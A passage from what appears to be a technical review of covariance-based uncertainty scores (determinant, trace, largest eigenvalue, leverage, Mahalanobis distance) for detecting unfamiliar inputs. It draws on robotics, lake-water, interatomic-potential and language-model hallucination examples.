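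The best argument for the determinant, when outputs are of different kinds, is that it avoids adding quantities in different units. For a robot's position and heading, a trace would add square metres to square radians. *Active SLAM* (2022), a review of robots that plan their own movements while mapping, describes several comparisons that favour the determinant. One concerned dead reckoning, where a robot tracks its position only from its own movements, so its uncertainty should keep growing. The determinant kept growing, but the trace and largest eigenvalue did not always. Another comparison found that all three scores grew properly with one mathematical representation of the robot's position, but only the determinant and the entropy did with another. These comparisons did not involve unfamiliar inputs, but they show that the choice of representation can affect whether the trace grows with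 uncertainty.

Dividing each output by its standard deviation over the training set before computing the covariance matrix makes the trace independent of the choice of units. The trace still depends on a judgement that one training standard deviation of depth matters as much as one of sideways position, but at least that judgement is explicit.

The determinant's advantage does not extend to nonlinear changes of the output. A model that predicts a single distance might have a standard deviation of 10 cm for an object 1 metre away and 50 cm for an object 10 metres away. With one output, the determinant is the variance, so the second prediction has the larger determinant. If the model predicts the logarithm of the distance instead, the standard deviations are roughly 0.1 and 0.05, and the first prediction has the larger determinant.

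Dividing by the size of the prediction does not always solve this problem. Auricchio, Giudici and Toscani (2024), in *How to measure multidimensional variation?*, compare four such ratios. One is the square root of the determinant's $n$th root divided by the squared length of the mean, and another uses the trace in place of the determinant's $n$th root. Neither is scale-invariant, because the length of the mean depends on the units. The first also loses the determinant's stable ranking, since a change of units alters the length by a different factor for each input. Of the four, only $1/\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$ is unaffected by the units.

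### When one direction has almost no variance

The determinant's main weakness is that one tiny eigenvalue can offset any number of large ones. For example, with three predicted quantities, the covariance matrix diag(100, 100, 0.000001) has determinant 0.01, while the identity matrix, with a variance of 1 in every direction, has determinant 1. The first prediction therefore gets the lower uncertainty score, although its standard deviation is ten times as large in two of the three directions. The trace reverses the ranking, with about 200 for the first prediction and 3 for the second.

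The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which here is about $4.6+4.6-13.8=-4.6$. Halving the variance of 0.000001 lowers this sum as much as halving one of the variances of 100, though only the second change would be noticeable in practice. *Robust estimation of precision matrices under cellwise contamination* (2015) calls the log-determinant "a very crude performance index" for this reason.

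A tiny eigenvalue that is the same for every input doesn't affect how the determinant ranks inputs, because it multiplies every determinant by the same constant. But if it varies between inputs, it can distort the ranking. Suppose a model predicts the three angles of a triangle and has learned almost exactly that they sum to 180 degrees. The variance of the sum might be $10^{-6}$ for one input and $10^{-8}$ for another, for reasons unrelated to whether either input is out of distribution. That factor of 100 would outweigh a ninefold difference in both of the other eigenvalues.

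### Singular matrices and their repairs

A two-member ensemble's epistemic covariance matrix for the ball is singular, so its determinant is zero and its log-determinant is minus infinity, whether the members disagree by a millimetre or a metre. In practice, rounding errors can turn these zero determinants into tiny positive or negative numbers, and sorting inputs by determinant would then order them by noise.

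One solution is to remove the redundant quantity. *Measures of Variability for Bayesian Network Graphical Structures* (2010) recommends reducing a singular matrix to a smaller one of full rank before taking the determinant. For a classifier, this means dropping one class. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, dropping any one class leaves a matrix whose determinant is the product of the three probabilities, 0.014.

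That product is a poor measure of uncertainty. It is about 0.000025 for probabilities of 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, and 0.000098 for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A classifier split almost evenly between two classes would therefore score as more certain than one that is 98% sure of its answer, just because its probability for the third class is close to zero. The traces are 0.50 and 0.04, which sensibly rank the near-even split as more uncertain.

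Geinitz and colleagues use the pseudo-determinant, which is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. The ball's epistemic matrix, computed from two ensemble members, has eigenvalues 5 and 0, so its pseudo-determinant is 5. This works well if every matrix has the same rank, such as when every input goes through the same small ensemble. But it requires deciding which eigenvalues count as zero. With eigenvalues of 5 and $10^{-9}$, the score is 5 if the small one counts as zero and $5\times10^{-9}$ if it does not.

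The most common repair is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every variance, which gives

$$\det(\Sigma+\varepsilon I)=\prod_i(\lambda_i+\varepsilon),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. The result is always positive. The constant can also decide the ranking, as the two three-dimensional matrices above show:

| $\varepsilon$ | diag(100, 100, 0.000001) | Identity |
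|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.11 | 1.00003 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 1.0003 |
| 0.001 | 10.01 | 1.003 |

Adding 0.0001 is enough to reverse the order, although it is tiny beside a variance of 100. As $\varepsilon$ becomes large compared with all the eigenvalues, the logarithm of the score approaches

$$n\log\varepsilon+\frac{\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma)}{\varepsilon},$$

and the inputs end up ranked by trace. Someone who tunes $\varepsilon$ is therefore choosing a point between the determinant and the trace. The constant also has units, so changing the units of one output can now affect the ranking. A sensible choice would be the square of the smallest error that matters. For the ball, $\varepsilon=0.01$ square centimetres would mean that spreads well below a millimetre hardly affect the score. It would also be wise to check whether the ranking survives a constant ten times larger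 or smaller.

A different numerical problem arises with many outputs. If 200 uncorrelated outputs each have a variance of 0.01, the determinant is $10^{-400}$, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero even though the matrix is far from singular. The log-determinant is an unremarkable $-921$. Given the Cholesky factor $L$ from the previous section, a program can compute it without ever forming the determinant:

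$$\log\det\Sigma=2\sum_i\log L_{ii}.$$

For the network with raw outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, the log-determinant is $2(a+c)$. If the network predicts a factor of the inverse covariance matrix instead, the sign changes, as in the likelihood that Barratt and Boyd (2021) derive in *Covariance Prediction via Convex Optimization*. Computing the log-determinant from the Cholesky factor prevents numbers from becoming too small to store, but it fails if the matrix is singular, because some $L_{ii}$ is then zero.

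Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Covariance Tensors*, avoid singular matrices by construction. Their network outputs a symmetric matrix $A$, and the covariance matrix is its matrix exponential, $\Sigma=\exp(A)$. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are the exponentials of those of $A$, so they are always positive, and the log-determinant of $\Sigma$ is the trace of $A$. For numerical safety, they also keep the eigenvalues of $A$ between $-4$ and 3, so those of $\Sigma$ stay between about 0.018 and 20.1. The lower limit works much like an added constant. The upper limit could matter more for OOD detection, because two very unfamiliar inputs that both reach it would get the same score.

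### Determinants do not add

The total covariance matrix is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic matrices, but the same is not true of their determinants. In the three-member example, the scores are:

| Matrix | Determinant | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.25 | 1 |
| Epistemic | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Total | 1.25 | 7/3 |

Unlike their traces, the determinants of the aleatoric and epistemic matrices do not generally add up to that of the total matrix. The noise variance is ½ in every direction, so the total matrix has eigenvalues $1+\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac13+\tfrac12$. Their product is $\tfrac54$, which is the sum of the two separate determinants, ¼ and ⅓, plus cross terms worth ⅔. The gap is larger in the two-member example, where the aleatoric determinant is 1, the epistemic determinant is 0 and the total matrix has determinant 6.

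Determinants therefore cannot divide total uncertainty into percentages. In the three-member example, the epistemic determinant is 27% of the total and the aleatoric determinant is 20%, which leaves 53% unassigned. The corresponding shares of the trace are 57% and 43%. Taking the $n$th root of the determinant helps a little. Pronzato and colleagues show that this root is concave, so the root for a sum of matrices is at least the sum of their roots. In the example, the epistemic root is 0.58 and the aleatoric root is 0.5, against 1.12 for the total. The two roots add up to the root for the total if the ellipses have the same shape and orientation, as they always do in evidential regression.

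The cross terms depend on how the two ellipses line up. Suppose the noise matrix is diag(4, 0.25). If the epistemic matrix is also diag(4, 0.25), the total is diag(8, 0.5), with determinant 4. If the epistemic matrix is diag(0.25, 4), the total is diag(4.25, 4.25), with determinant 18.1. In both cases, the noise and epistemic matrices each have determinant 1, and the trace of the total is 8.5. The determinant of the total rises most when the members disagree in a direction with little noise. This seems desirable, because noise can't account for their disagreement there.

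Dividing the total determinant by the aleatoric one makes use of this. The ratio is 5 for the three-member ensemble and 6 for the two-member one, so it reflects disagreement even when the epistemic matrix is singular. A linear change of units does not affect it. Half the logarithm of the ratio is a Gaussian approximation to the mutual information that Malinin and colleagues considered. The approximation can be loose. It gives 0.90 nats for the two-member ensemble, but learning which of two equally plausible members is right provides at most $\log2\approx0.69$ nats.

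In the three-member example, the noise also acts like the repair for singular matrices, because the total matrix is the epistemic matrix with 0.5 added to each variance. If a score based on the total determinant detects OOD inputs better than one based on the epistemic determinant, part of the improvement may come from the noise adding variance in directions where the epistemic matrix has little or none.

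### A comparison on crystals

Liu and colleagues compared several scores using a network that predicts a crystal's dielectric tensor, which describes how the material responds to an electric field in different directions. The tensor has six independent components, so the covariance matrix is six by six. The network's design ensures that the predicted uncertainty rotates with the crystal. They trained the network on 4,236 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database, and tested it on 281.

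They ranked the test crystals by a score, discarded the most uncertain 10% and measured the mean absolute error on the rest. Ranking by largest eigenvalue reduced the error by 3.1% relative to the full test set, and ranking by trace reduced it by 0.8%. When they discarded 20%, ranking by largest eigenvalue still reduced the error, but ranking by trace could leave it slightly higher than on the full set. They put the direct advantage of the largest eigenvalue over the trace at about 1.5%, although the two reductions at 10% imply about 2.3%. Both figures are small, and because the test discards only 28 crystals, a few bad predictions could account for either.

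The small gap is unsurprising, because most scores should give similar rankings when the covariance ellipsoids are fairly round. Here the largest eigenvalue was on average only 3.8 times the smallest, and never more than 16.4 times.

A diagonal-only model, which treats the six components as independent, ranked the crystals worse than either score computed from the full matrix. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the missing covariances, but the trace ignores them too, since it uses only the diagonal of the full matrix. The diagonal model was a separately trained network, and its predictions were also less accurate, with a mean absolute error of 2.25 compared with 1.55 for the full-matrix model. Its poor ranking is therefore better evidence for training with a full matrix than for choosing a particular score.

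Liu and colleagues did not test the determinant as a ranking score, and their comparison concerns wrong predictions, not unfamiliar inputs. In a separate experiment on unfamiliar inputs, they replaced atoms in the test crystals with elements absent from training, such as uranium and plutonium. The largest eigenvalue rose from 2.71 to 5.23 as the share of replaced atoms reached 100%. The rise is encouraging, but these are typical values, and a threshold's usefulness depends on how much the scores of familiar and altered crystals overlap. The experiment also used only the largest eigenvalue, so it does not show whether another score would have separated the two groups better.

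### Choosing a score

The log-determinant is a good default when the outputs have different units and every matrix is far from singular. It measures the overall size of the region where the outcome may lie and accounts for correlations between outputs. The trace is safer for class probabilities or for an epistemic matrix from a small ensemble. It also suits cases where the outputs share a unit and the harm from a mistake grows with squared distance, or where the user wants to report how much of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

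The largest eigenvalue suits applications where a large error in any direction is dangerous, such as placing a robot's hand near a person. Like the trace, it needs outputs on a common scale. For very large matrices, it also takes less computation than the determinant, which depends on every eigenvalue. *OASIS* (2023), a method for positioning a robot's sensors, makes this point about the corresponding score for the inverse matrix. The difference is negligible for a model with a handful of outputs. The smallest eigenvalue is a poor warning score, since it can be tiny even when the predictive variance is large in every other direction.

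Sometimes a user cares about one particular combination of the outputs. Geinitz and colleagues include the sum of all the entries in a covariance matrix among their scores, which is the variance of the outputs' total. If a model predicts electricity demand for each district in a city, this score could flag days when the city's total demand is uncertain. More generally, $w^\top\Sigma w$ is the variance of the sum of the outputs weighted by $w$. A user who knows which combination matters can measure its uncertainty directly this way, but the score will miss an unfamiliar input whose uncertainty lies in some other direction.

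## Determinants, leverage and distance from the training data

The determinant discussed so far measures the size of the covariance matrix that a model attaches to a prediction. Work on unfamiliar inputs also uses two determinants that describe the training data. The first is the determinant of a matrix built from the training inputs, and the score is the factor by which adding or removing a point changes it. The second is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the training features, the intermediate values a network computes from an input. It appears in the density of a Gaussian fitted to those features.

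These determinants are easy to confuse because researchers use "D-optimality" for both predictive covariances and training sets. The confusion does little harm in a linear model, where the size of the predictive covariance and the change in the training determinant rank inputs in the same order, but in other models the rankings can differ.

### What one more point does to a determinant

Write each training input as a vector $v$, and let $S$ be the sum of $vv^\top$ over the training set. Adding another input turns $S$ into $S+vv^\top$, and the matrix determinant lemma gives the new determinant:

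$$\det(S+vv^\top)=\det S\,\left(1+v^\top S^{-1}v\right).$$

The lemma follows from factoring $S+vv^\top$ as $S(I+S^{-1}vv^\top)$, whose determinant is $\det S$ times $\det(I+S^{-1}vv^\top)$. The matrix $I+S^{-1}vv^\top$ leaves every vector perpendicular to $v$ unchanged and multiplies $S^{-1}v$ by $1+v^\top S^{-1}v$. One of its eigenvalues is therefore $1+v^\top S^{-1}v$ and the rest are 1, so their product is the factor in the lemma.

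The quantity $v^\top S^{-1}v$ has the same form as the equation of the ellipse around the ball's predicted position. It is a squared distance, measured in units of the training data's spread. A point that enlarges the determinant a lot lies far out in a direction where the training inputs vary little. Removing a point from the set changes both plus signs to minus signs.

For example, a model might fit a straight line to the five training inputs $-2,-1,0,1,2$. Each input becomes the vector $(1,x)$, with the 1 for the intercept, so $S$ is diag(5, 10) and its determinant is 50. The squared distance is $\tfrac15+\tfrac{x^2}{10}$. It is 1.8 for a new input at 4, and adding that input raises the determinant to $50\times(1+1.8)=140$. It is 0.6 for the training input at 2, and removing that input lowers the determinant to $50\times(1-0.6)=20$.

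### Wilks's outlier ratio

Wilks, who had proposed the generalised variance in 1932, turned the removal of a point into a test for outliers in 1963. His statistic compares the scatter matrix $A$, the sum of the outer products of the deviations from the mean, with the matrix $A_{-i}$ that remains after observation $i$ has gone. With $N$ observations, the lemma gives

$$\frac{\det A_{-i}}{\det A}=1-\frac{N}{(N-1)^2}\,D_i^2,\qquad D_i^2=(x_i-\bar x)^\top\hat\Sigma_x^{-1}(x_i-\bar x),$$

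where $\bar x$ and $\hat\Sigma_x$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the observations and $D_i$ is the Mahalanobis distance of observation $i$. A small ratio marks an outlier, because much of the scatter disappears with the point. In the example, removing the input at 2 halves the scatter from 10 to 5. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.6, and the formula gives the same ratio of 0.5.

The ratio suits monitoring a production process one item at a time. Quality engineers often monitor a process by computing the determinant of a batch's covariance matrix, but a single item has no covariance matrix of its own. In *A Review of Dispersion Control Charts for Multivariate Individual Observations*, Ajadi, Wang and Zwetsloot (2019) found 30 articles on monitoring individual items. Three use Wilks's statistic and eight use a trace.

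The ratio can fail to reveal outliers that come in groups. If one input at 100 is added to the five above, removing it again lowers the scatter to about 0.1% of its value, so it is clearly an outlier. With two inputs at 100, removing either one leaves a ratio of 0.58, which is less suspicious than the 0.5 for the ordinary input at 2 in the clean data. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) calls this the masking effect and describes it for deformed metal parts from a press, which distort the mean and the covariance matrix so much that their own distances come out small.

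One remedy is the minimum covariance determinant estimator. It searches for the most concentrated subset of a fixed size, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and measures distances from that subset. Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026) point out in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Covariance in High Dimensions* that such methods need at least half the cases to be clean. Random errors in just 1% of the entries can violate this condition, because with 100 variables they affect about 63% of the cases.

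### Leverage and Cook's hull

In linear regression, the squared distance in the lemma has a name of its own. If $X$ holds the training inputs as rows, the leverage of an input $x$ is

$$h(x)=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x.$$

The leverage of a training input is the weight its own outcome has in the model's prediction at that input. The input at 2 has leverage 0.6, so raising its outcome by 1 would raise the fitted line at that point by 0.6. The same formula gives the leverage of a new input, even though its outcome is not yet known. Multiplying that leverage by the noise variance gives the variance of the fitted line at the new input. When the model has an intercept, leverage equals $\tfrac1N+\tfrac{D^2}{N-1}$, where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, so the two rank inputs identically.

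In 1979, Dennis Cook used leverage to mark the limits of the training data. A new input lies inside his "independent variable hull" if its leverage is no higher than the highest leverage in the training set. For the five inputs, this limit is 0.6, so the hull runs from $-2$ to 2, and a prediction at 4 is an extrapolation.

*On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* (Conn, Johnson and Boveng, 2015) describes the hull as the smallest convex set that contains the training inputs. The leverage test accepts inputs inside an ellipsoid, which is usually larger. With training inputs at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the mean is 3.2 and the test accepts anything from $-3.6$ to 10, although no training input is negative. One extreme training input stretches the accepted range in both directions.

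The hull also depends on which terms the model contains, and it can have holes. Suppose the training inputs are $-3,-2,2,3$. For a straight line, an input at 0 has a leverage of 0.25, the lowest possible. With a squared term added, the leverage at 0 is 1.94, well above the training maximum of 0.85. The four points determine a line's height at 0 fairly well, but small changes in their outcomes can move a parabola far up or down in the gap between $-2$ and $2$. Conn and colleagues show such holes in simulated data with one and two input variables.

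Conn and colleagues also extended the hull to models with no simple formula for leverage, using the variance of the predicted mean instead. A prediction counts as an extrapolation if its variance exceeds the highest variance at any training input. Their simulations placed animals on a grid of 900 cells and counted them in 45. In one run where cells near a base camp were more likely to be surveyed, the estimated population was 57% too high for the whole grid and 16% too high for the cells inside the hull. They chose that run to illustrate bad extrapolation, so the size of the improvement is not typical, but they report that restricting predictions to the hull substantially reduced bias overall. When fitted to real counts of ribbon seals in the Bering Sea, two of their three models predicted implausibly many seals along the southern edge of the study area, and most of those predictions fell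 outside the hull.

### The lake study

In *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis of extrapolation from one predicted quantity to several. They wanted to know which lakes in the American Midwest and Northeast were too unlike the sampled ones for their model to be trusted. The model, a linear regression with correlated noise, jointly predicted the logarithms of four water measures: total nitrogen, total phosphorus, chlorophyll (a sign of algae) and water clarity. Its inputs described the lake and its surroundings, including depth, elevation, road density and the share of forest and farmland. It covered 8,910 lakes, some with all four measurements, some with one to three, and some with none.

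For every lake, Bartley and colleagues computed the four-by-four covariance matrix of the predicted means. This matrix excludes the noise in the outcomes, so it represents epistemic uncertainty. They used its trace or determinant as a score and compared the scores of unsampled lakes with four cutoffs taken from the sampled lakes. The second cutoff is the highest score among the sampled lakes, excluding those whose inputs give them unusual influence on the fit.

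| Cutoff from the sampled lakes | Flagged by trace | Flagged by determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score without influential lakes | 1 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 9 | 8 |
| 95th percentile | 33 | 37 |

The choice of cutoff mattered far more than the choice of score. Bartley and colleagues warn that if the highest score in the sample is used as the cutoff, one unusual lake can determine the cutoff for every other input, the same problem as with the stretched hull above. They recommend the determinant unless all the outputs share a scale.

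Most of the flagged lakes had an unusual combination of inputs, though each input was ordinary by itself. A decision tree fitted to the determinant's flags at the 95th percentile picked out lakes with more than 26 km of shoreline at elevations of 279 m or higher. Long shorelines and high elevations are associated with reservoirs, and Bartley and colleagues suggest that the score may have been flagging reservoirs. Their database did not distinguish reservoirs from natural lakes, so they could not check.

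The study is limited as evidence about detection because it had no lakes labelled as OOD. By construction, about 5% of the sampled lakes exceed the 95th percentile, which fixes the false alarm rate on the data used for fitting. Without known OOD cases, there is no detection rate to compare with it, so an ROC curve can't be drawn. The table shows how many lakes each score flags, but a higher count could mean more correct detections or more false alarms.

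Bartley and colleagues also scored predictions of nitrogen alone, using whichever of the other three measures a lake had. The four cutoffs flagged 0, 2, 73 and 386 of 5,031 lakes. The last is 7.7%, somewhat above the 5% expected if these lakes resembled the sampled ones. But knowing a lake's phosphorus narrows the prediction of its nitrogen, so a lake can score high either because its inputs are unfamiliar or because few measurements were taken there.

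### Why trace and determinant disagreed

In the simplest version of the lake model, the two scores could not have disagreed. Suppose every training lake has all four measurements and the prior on the coefficients is flat, meaning that it favours no values over others. If the noise covariance $\Sigma$ were known, the covariance of the predicted means at input $x$ would be $h(x)\Sigma$. The centre of the prediction does not depend on $\Sigma$, so averaging over the plausible noise matrices gives

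$$V(x)=h(x)\,\bar\Sigma,$$

where $\bar\Sigma$ is their average. This matrix is the same for every lake, and only the leverage changes. With four outputs,

$$\operatorname{trace}V(x)=h(x)\operatorname{trace}\bar\Sigma,\qquad \det V(x)=h(x)^4\det\bar\Sigma.$$

Both scores rise with leverage, so they rank all lakes identically and flag the same ones at any cutoff defined by rank. The outputs affect only the scale of the scores. A multivariate model of this kind therefore detects out-of-distribution inputs no better than leverage alone. The formula also matches evidential regression, where the epistemic matrix is the noise matrix divided by $\kappa$, the number of "virtual observations". Leverage corresponds to $1/\kappa$ and equals $1/N$ at the mean of $N$ training inputs, so at that point $\kappa$ equals the number of training points.

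The pattern no longer holds when measurements are missing, because each output then has its own training inputs and its own leverage. Suppose one output has outcomes at all five inputs from $-2$ to 2, a second has them only at $-2$, $-1$ and 0, and the noise is uncorrelated and has variance 1.

| New input | Leverage, first output | Leverage, second output | Trace | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
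| 2 | 0.60 | 4.83 | 5.43 | 2.90 |
| $-3.5$ | 1.43 | 3.46 | 4.88 | 4.93 |

The trace ranks the input at 2 as less familiar than the input at $-3.5$, and the determinant reverses that order. Missing responses alone can therefore produce disagreements like those in the lake study, where more than half the lakes seem to have lacked a nitrogen measurement.

Bartley and colleagues did not test this explanation, and there are others. Their prior was not flat, but with a variance of 100 for each coefficient it was probably too weak to matter. They estimated each covariance matrix from 20,000 simulated draws, which leaves a random error of at least about 1% in each variance and could move lakes near a cutoff to either side of it. Their fitting procedure also drew outcomes with the noise included. If those draws went into the matrices, the random error would matter much more, because the average leverage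 in a data set of this size is well below 1%. Refitting the model to the lakes with all four measurements would show whether missing responses are the cause, since the two rankings should agree if they are.

### The extrapolation grade

Materials scientists use the change in a training determinant directly. A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, called a configuration, and the forces on the atoms, with far less computation than a quantum-mechanical calculation. During a simulation, the atoms can drift into configurations unlike any in the training set, and the predicted forces may then be badly wrong.

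Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, introduced a test for this. Their potential computes $m$ features of a configuration, written as a row $b$, and predicts the energy as a weighted sum of them. An algorithm called MaxVol selects $m$ training configurations whose feature rows form a square matrix $A$ with as large a determinant as it can find. For a new configuration, the test computes

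$$c=b\,A^{-1},\qquad \gamma=\max_k|c_k|.$$

Replacing a selected configuration (row $k$ of $A$) with the new one multiplies the absolute value of the determinant by $|c_k|$. The extrapolation grade $\gamma$ is the largest of these factors. The new configuration's predicted energy is a weighted sum of the selected configurations' predicted energies, with weights $c_k$. If no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, Podryabinkin and Shapeev call the prediction an interpolation. The test needs no quantum-mechanical calculation for the new configuration.

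In one example, the system has a single coordinate $x$ between $-4$ and 4 and two features, $x^2$ and $x^3$. The best pair of training points is $-4$ and 4, which gives a determinant of 2,048. At $x=2$ the weights are about 0.06 and 0.19, so the grade is 0.19. At $x=5$ they are about $-0.20$ and 1.76, and replacing the point at 4 with this one would raise the determinant to 3,600, 1.76 times as large.

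The grade is closely related to leverage. The leverage of the new configuration relative to the selected set is the sum of the squared weights, $cc^\top=b(A^\top A)^{-1}b^\top$, while the grade is the largest weight. Neither changes when a feature's units change, as *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) points out for the grade. *Accelerating high-throughput searches for new alloys with active learning of interatomic potentials* (2018) extends the grade to potentials that are not linear in their parameters.

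Podryabinkin and Shapeev tested the grade $\gamma$ in simulations of lithium. For 95% of configurations, the typical force error was between $0.04\gamma$ and $0.22\gamma$ electronvolts per ångström, so the grade gave the error's rough order of magnitude. They then ran simulations in which any grade above a threshold triggered a quantum-mechanical calculation and retraining of the potential. A threshold of 1 led to 3,712 calculations, a threshold of 2 to 873 and a threshold of 11 to 397. The largest force error was 0.13 electronvolts per ångström with thresholds of 1 and 2, and 0.31 with a threshold of 11.

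Another of their experiments is closer to OOD detection. They heated a simulated crystal from 450 to 900 kelvin, above its melting point. Most of the new calculations came between 200 and 300 femtoseconds after the change, just as the crystal turned liquid, although the method had no information about the temperature. The high grades for the liquid were justified, since a potential trained only on crystals at 300 kelvin had a force error of 0.016 on similar crystals and 12.1 on the liquid.

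*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gives two thresholds in current use. A grade above 1 indicates extrapolation, and a grade above roughly 10 means the configuration is too extreme to trust even temporarily.

### The grade against ensembles

An ensemble can also detect these failures. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ensembles with the grade on tungsten, scoring each configuration by the largest deviation of any ensemble member from the average. In the first trial, the training set held stretched crystals, snapshots from simulations and simple defects, and the test set held more complicated defects. With their most accurate type of potential, the grade missed less than 1% of the test configurations. An ensemble score based on forces missed about 16%, and one based on energies missed about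 33%.

The grade used one potential, while the ensembles needed at least ten members to give stable flag rates. For single atoms, the gap was smaller: the grade flagged 64% and the ensemble 55%. Both methods failed to flag some atoms with force errors near 1 electronvolt per ångström and flagged others with errors of only 0.05.

In the second, much harder trial, Shuang and colleagues trained on 30 stretched crystals and 30 tiny spheres of tungsten in a vacuum, and tested on defects that resembled neither. The grade flagged 75.4% of the test configurations and 10% of their atoms. The ensemble flagged 0.076% and 0.265%, a near-total failure. Its threshold depended on the training data. The spheres, with their difficult surfaces, had far larger errors than the stretched crystals and pushed the threshold too high for everything else.

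A plausible explanation for the grade's own decline is that a determinant measures how much space the training set spans but does not detect gaps inside it. If the set contains two very different groups of configurations, it spans a large space, and a new configuration between the groups can have a grade below 1 without resembling either. Consistent with this explanation, Shuang and colleagues found that detection improved substantially when they divided the training set into clusters of similar configurations and computed the grade within each.

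These comparisons measure how often each method flags unfamiliar configurations. A method that flagged everything would reach 100%, so the 99% in the first trial is impressive only if the method rarely flags new configurations that resemble the training data. The ensemble's near-zero rates in the second trial are easier to interpret, because its threshold was evidently useless there whatever its false-alarm rate. But a better threshold might have worked, since the ensemble's scores still correlated strongly with the force errors.

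Computing the grade can also require a lot of memory for large training sets. In *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys* (2026), one software package ran out of memory on more than 100,000 structures with 16 elements, so the benchmark used only an ensemble for that type of potential.

### Mahalanobis and density scores for networks

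For a neural network, raw inputs such as pixels are a poor basis for measuring distance, so detectors usually work with features from one of the last layers. The Mahalanobis score fits a mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ to the training features of each class $c$. It then assigns a new input, with features $z$, the distance to the nearest class:

$$\min_c\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)}.$$

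This is the distance in Wilks's formula, with one mean per class. A model with no classes can use a single mean and covariance matrix for all the training features.

A density score treats each class as a Gaussian and flags inputs where the density is low. With $k$ features, the negative log-density for class $c$ is

$$\tfrac12(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)+\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c+\tfrac k2\log2\pi.$$

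If all classes share one covariance matrix, the determinant term is constant and the nearest class's density ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis score does. If each class has its own matrix, the determinant term can change the ranking. Suppose there are two features and two classes far apart, one with variance 1 in every direction and the other with variance 9. The determinants are 1 and 81, so every input near the looser class carries a penalty of $\tfrac12\log81\approx2.2$. An input at the exact centre of the looser class then gets the same score as one about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre of the tighter class, whereas the Mahalanobis score would give the first input a distance of zero. Either behaviour can be reasonable, and the penalty reflects the fact that the looser class's training examples are spread more thinly.

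Both scores depend on a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which is hard to get with thousands of features. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) drew 5,000 training points with 2,000 features from a known Gaussian, sizes comparable to one class of CIFAR-10 in a common network. The true distance of a typical point from the mean is about 45. With the estimated matrix, an OOD input had to be more than 62 from the mean to stand out from new points drawn from the same Gaussian. With 20,000 training points, this threshold fell to about 50.

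With 5,000 training points and 2,000 features, the average training point has a leverage of 0.4, so each point noticeably affects the covariance matrix used to measure its own distance. Training points therefore look closer than they should, and new points look farther away even if they are familiar, which makes near-OOD inputs hard to distinguish from familiar new ones. The minimum covariance determinant estimator, a remedy for masking, is a poor choice here because Maciejewski and colleagues found that it widened the gap between training and new points. Sharing one matrix among all classes, or ignoring the covariances between features, reduces the number of quantities to estimate, but neither was best on every image benchmark they tried.

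### When distance and spread agree

A distance score depends on where an input lies relative to the training inputs, whereas a predictive determinant depends on how widely the possible outcomes spread. The linear model connects them exactly. With complete data and a flat prior, the total covariance matrix at $x$ is $(1+h(x))\bar\Sigma$, so for $n$ predicted quantities

$$\frac{\det\text{(total)}}{\det\text{(aleatoric)}}=(1+h(x))^n.$$

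By the lemma, adding $x$ to the training set would also multiply $\det(X^\top X)$ by $1+h(x)$. For the five inputs and a new one at 4, that factor is 2.8. At the new input, the total variance of a model with one output is 2.8 times the noise variance, and the total determinant of a model with two outputs is 7.84 times the noise determinant.

The match between determinant and distance depends on constant noise and a fixed set of features. If the noise varies, a steering network may predict a wide range of angles for a foggy road even when the training data contain thousands of similar roads, so the total determinant is large while the distance is small. The opposite can happen if an input is extreme only in a feature that no ensemble member uses. The members' predictions agree, so the epistemic determinant stays small, but the Mahalanobis distance still includes that feature and is large.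 When outputs are bounded, as probabilities are, predictive variance can shrink far from the training data, so Bartley and colleagues recommend using leverage instead for such models.

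## Determinant scores for repeated answers from language models

A language model answers in text, so its prediction has no covariance matrix. Several detectors build a similar matrix by asking a model the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers. If the answers differ widely in meaning, the matrix's determinant is large and the detector flags the question. These detectors are designed to find hallucinations (false or made-up statements) or ambiguous questions, not inputs unlike the training data.

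### From answers to a determinant

An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. To score a question, a detector embeds $n$ answers, scales each vector to length 1 and puts the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. The entries of $V^\top V$, called the Gram matrix, are then the cosine similarities between pairs of answers. The score is

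$$\log\det(V^\top V+\varepsilon I),$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the determinant positive when two answers are identical. For two answers whose vectors meet at an angle $\theta$, and with $\varepsilon=0$,

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&\cos\theta\\\cos\theta&1\end{pmatrix}=1-\cos^2\theta=\sin^2\theta,$$

which is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. The constant adds about $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$, the scores are:

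| Angle | Determinant | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.0000000002 | $-22.3$ |
| 1° | 0.0003 | $-8.1$ |
| 10° | 0.03 | $-3.5$ |
| 60° | 0.75 | $-0.3$ |
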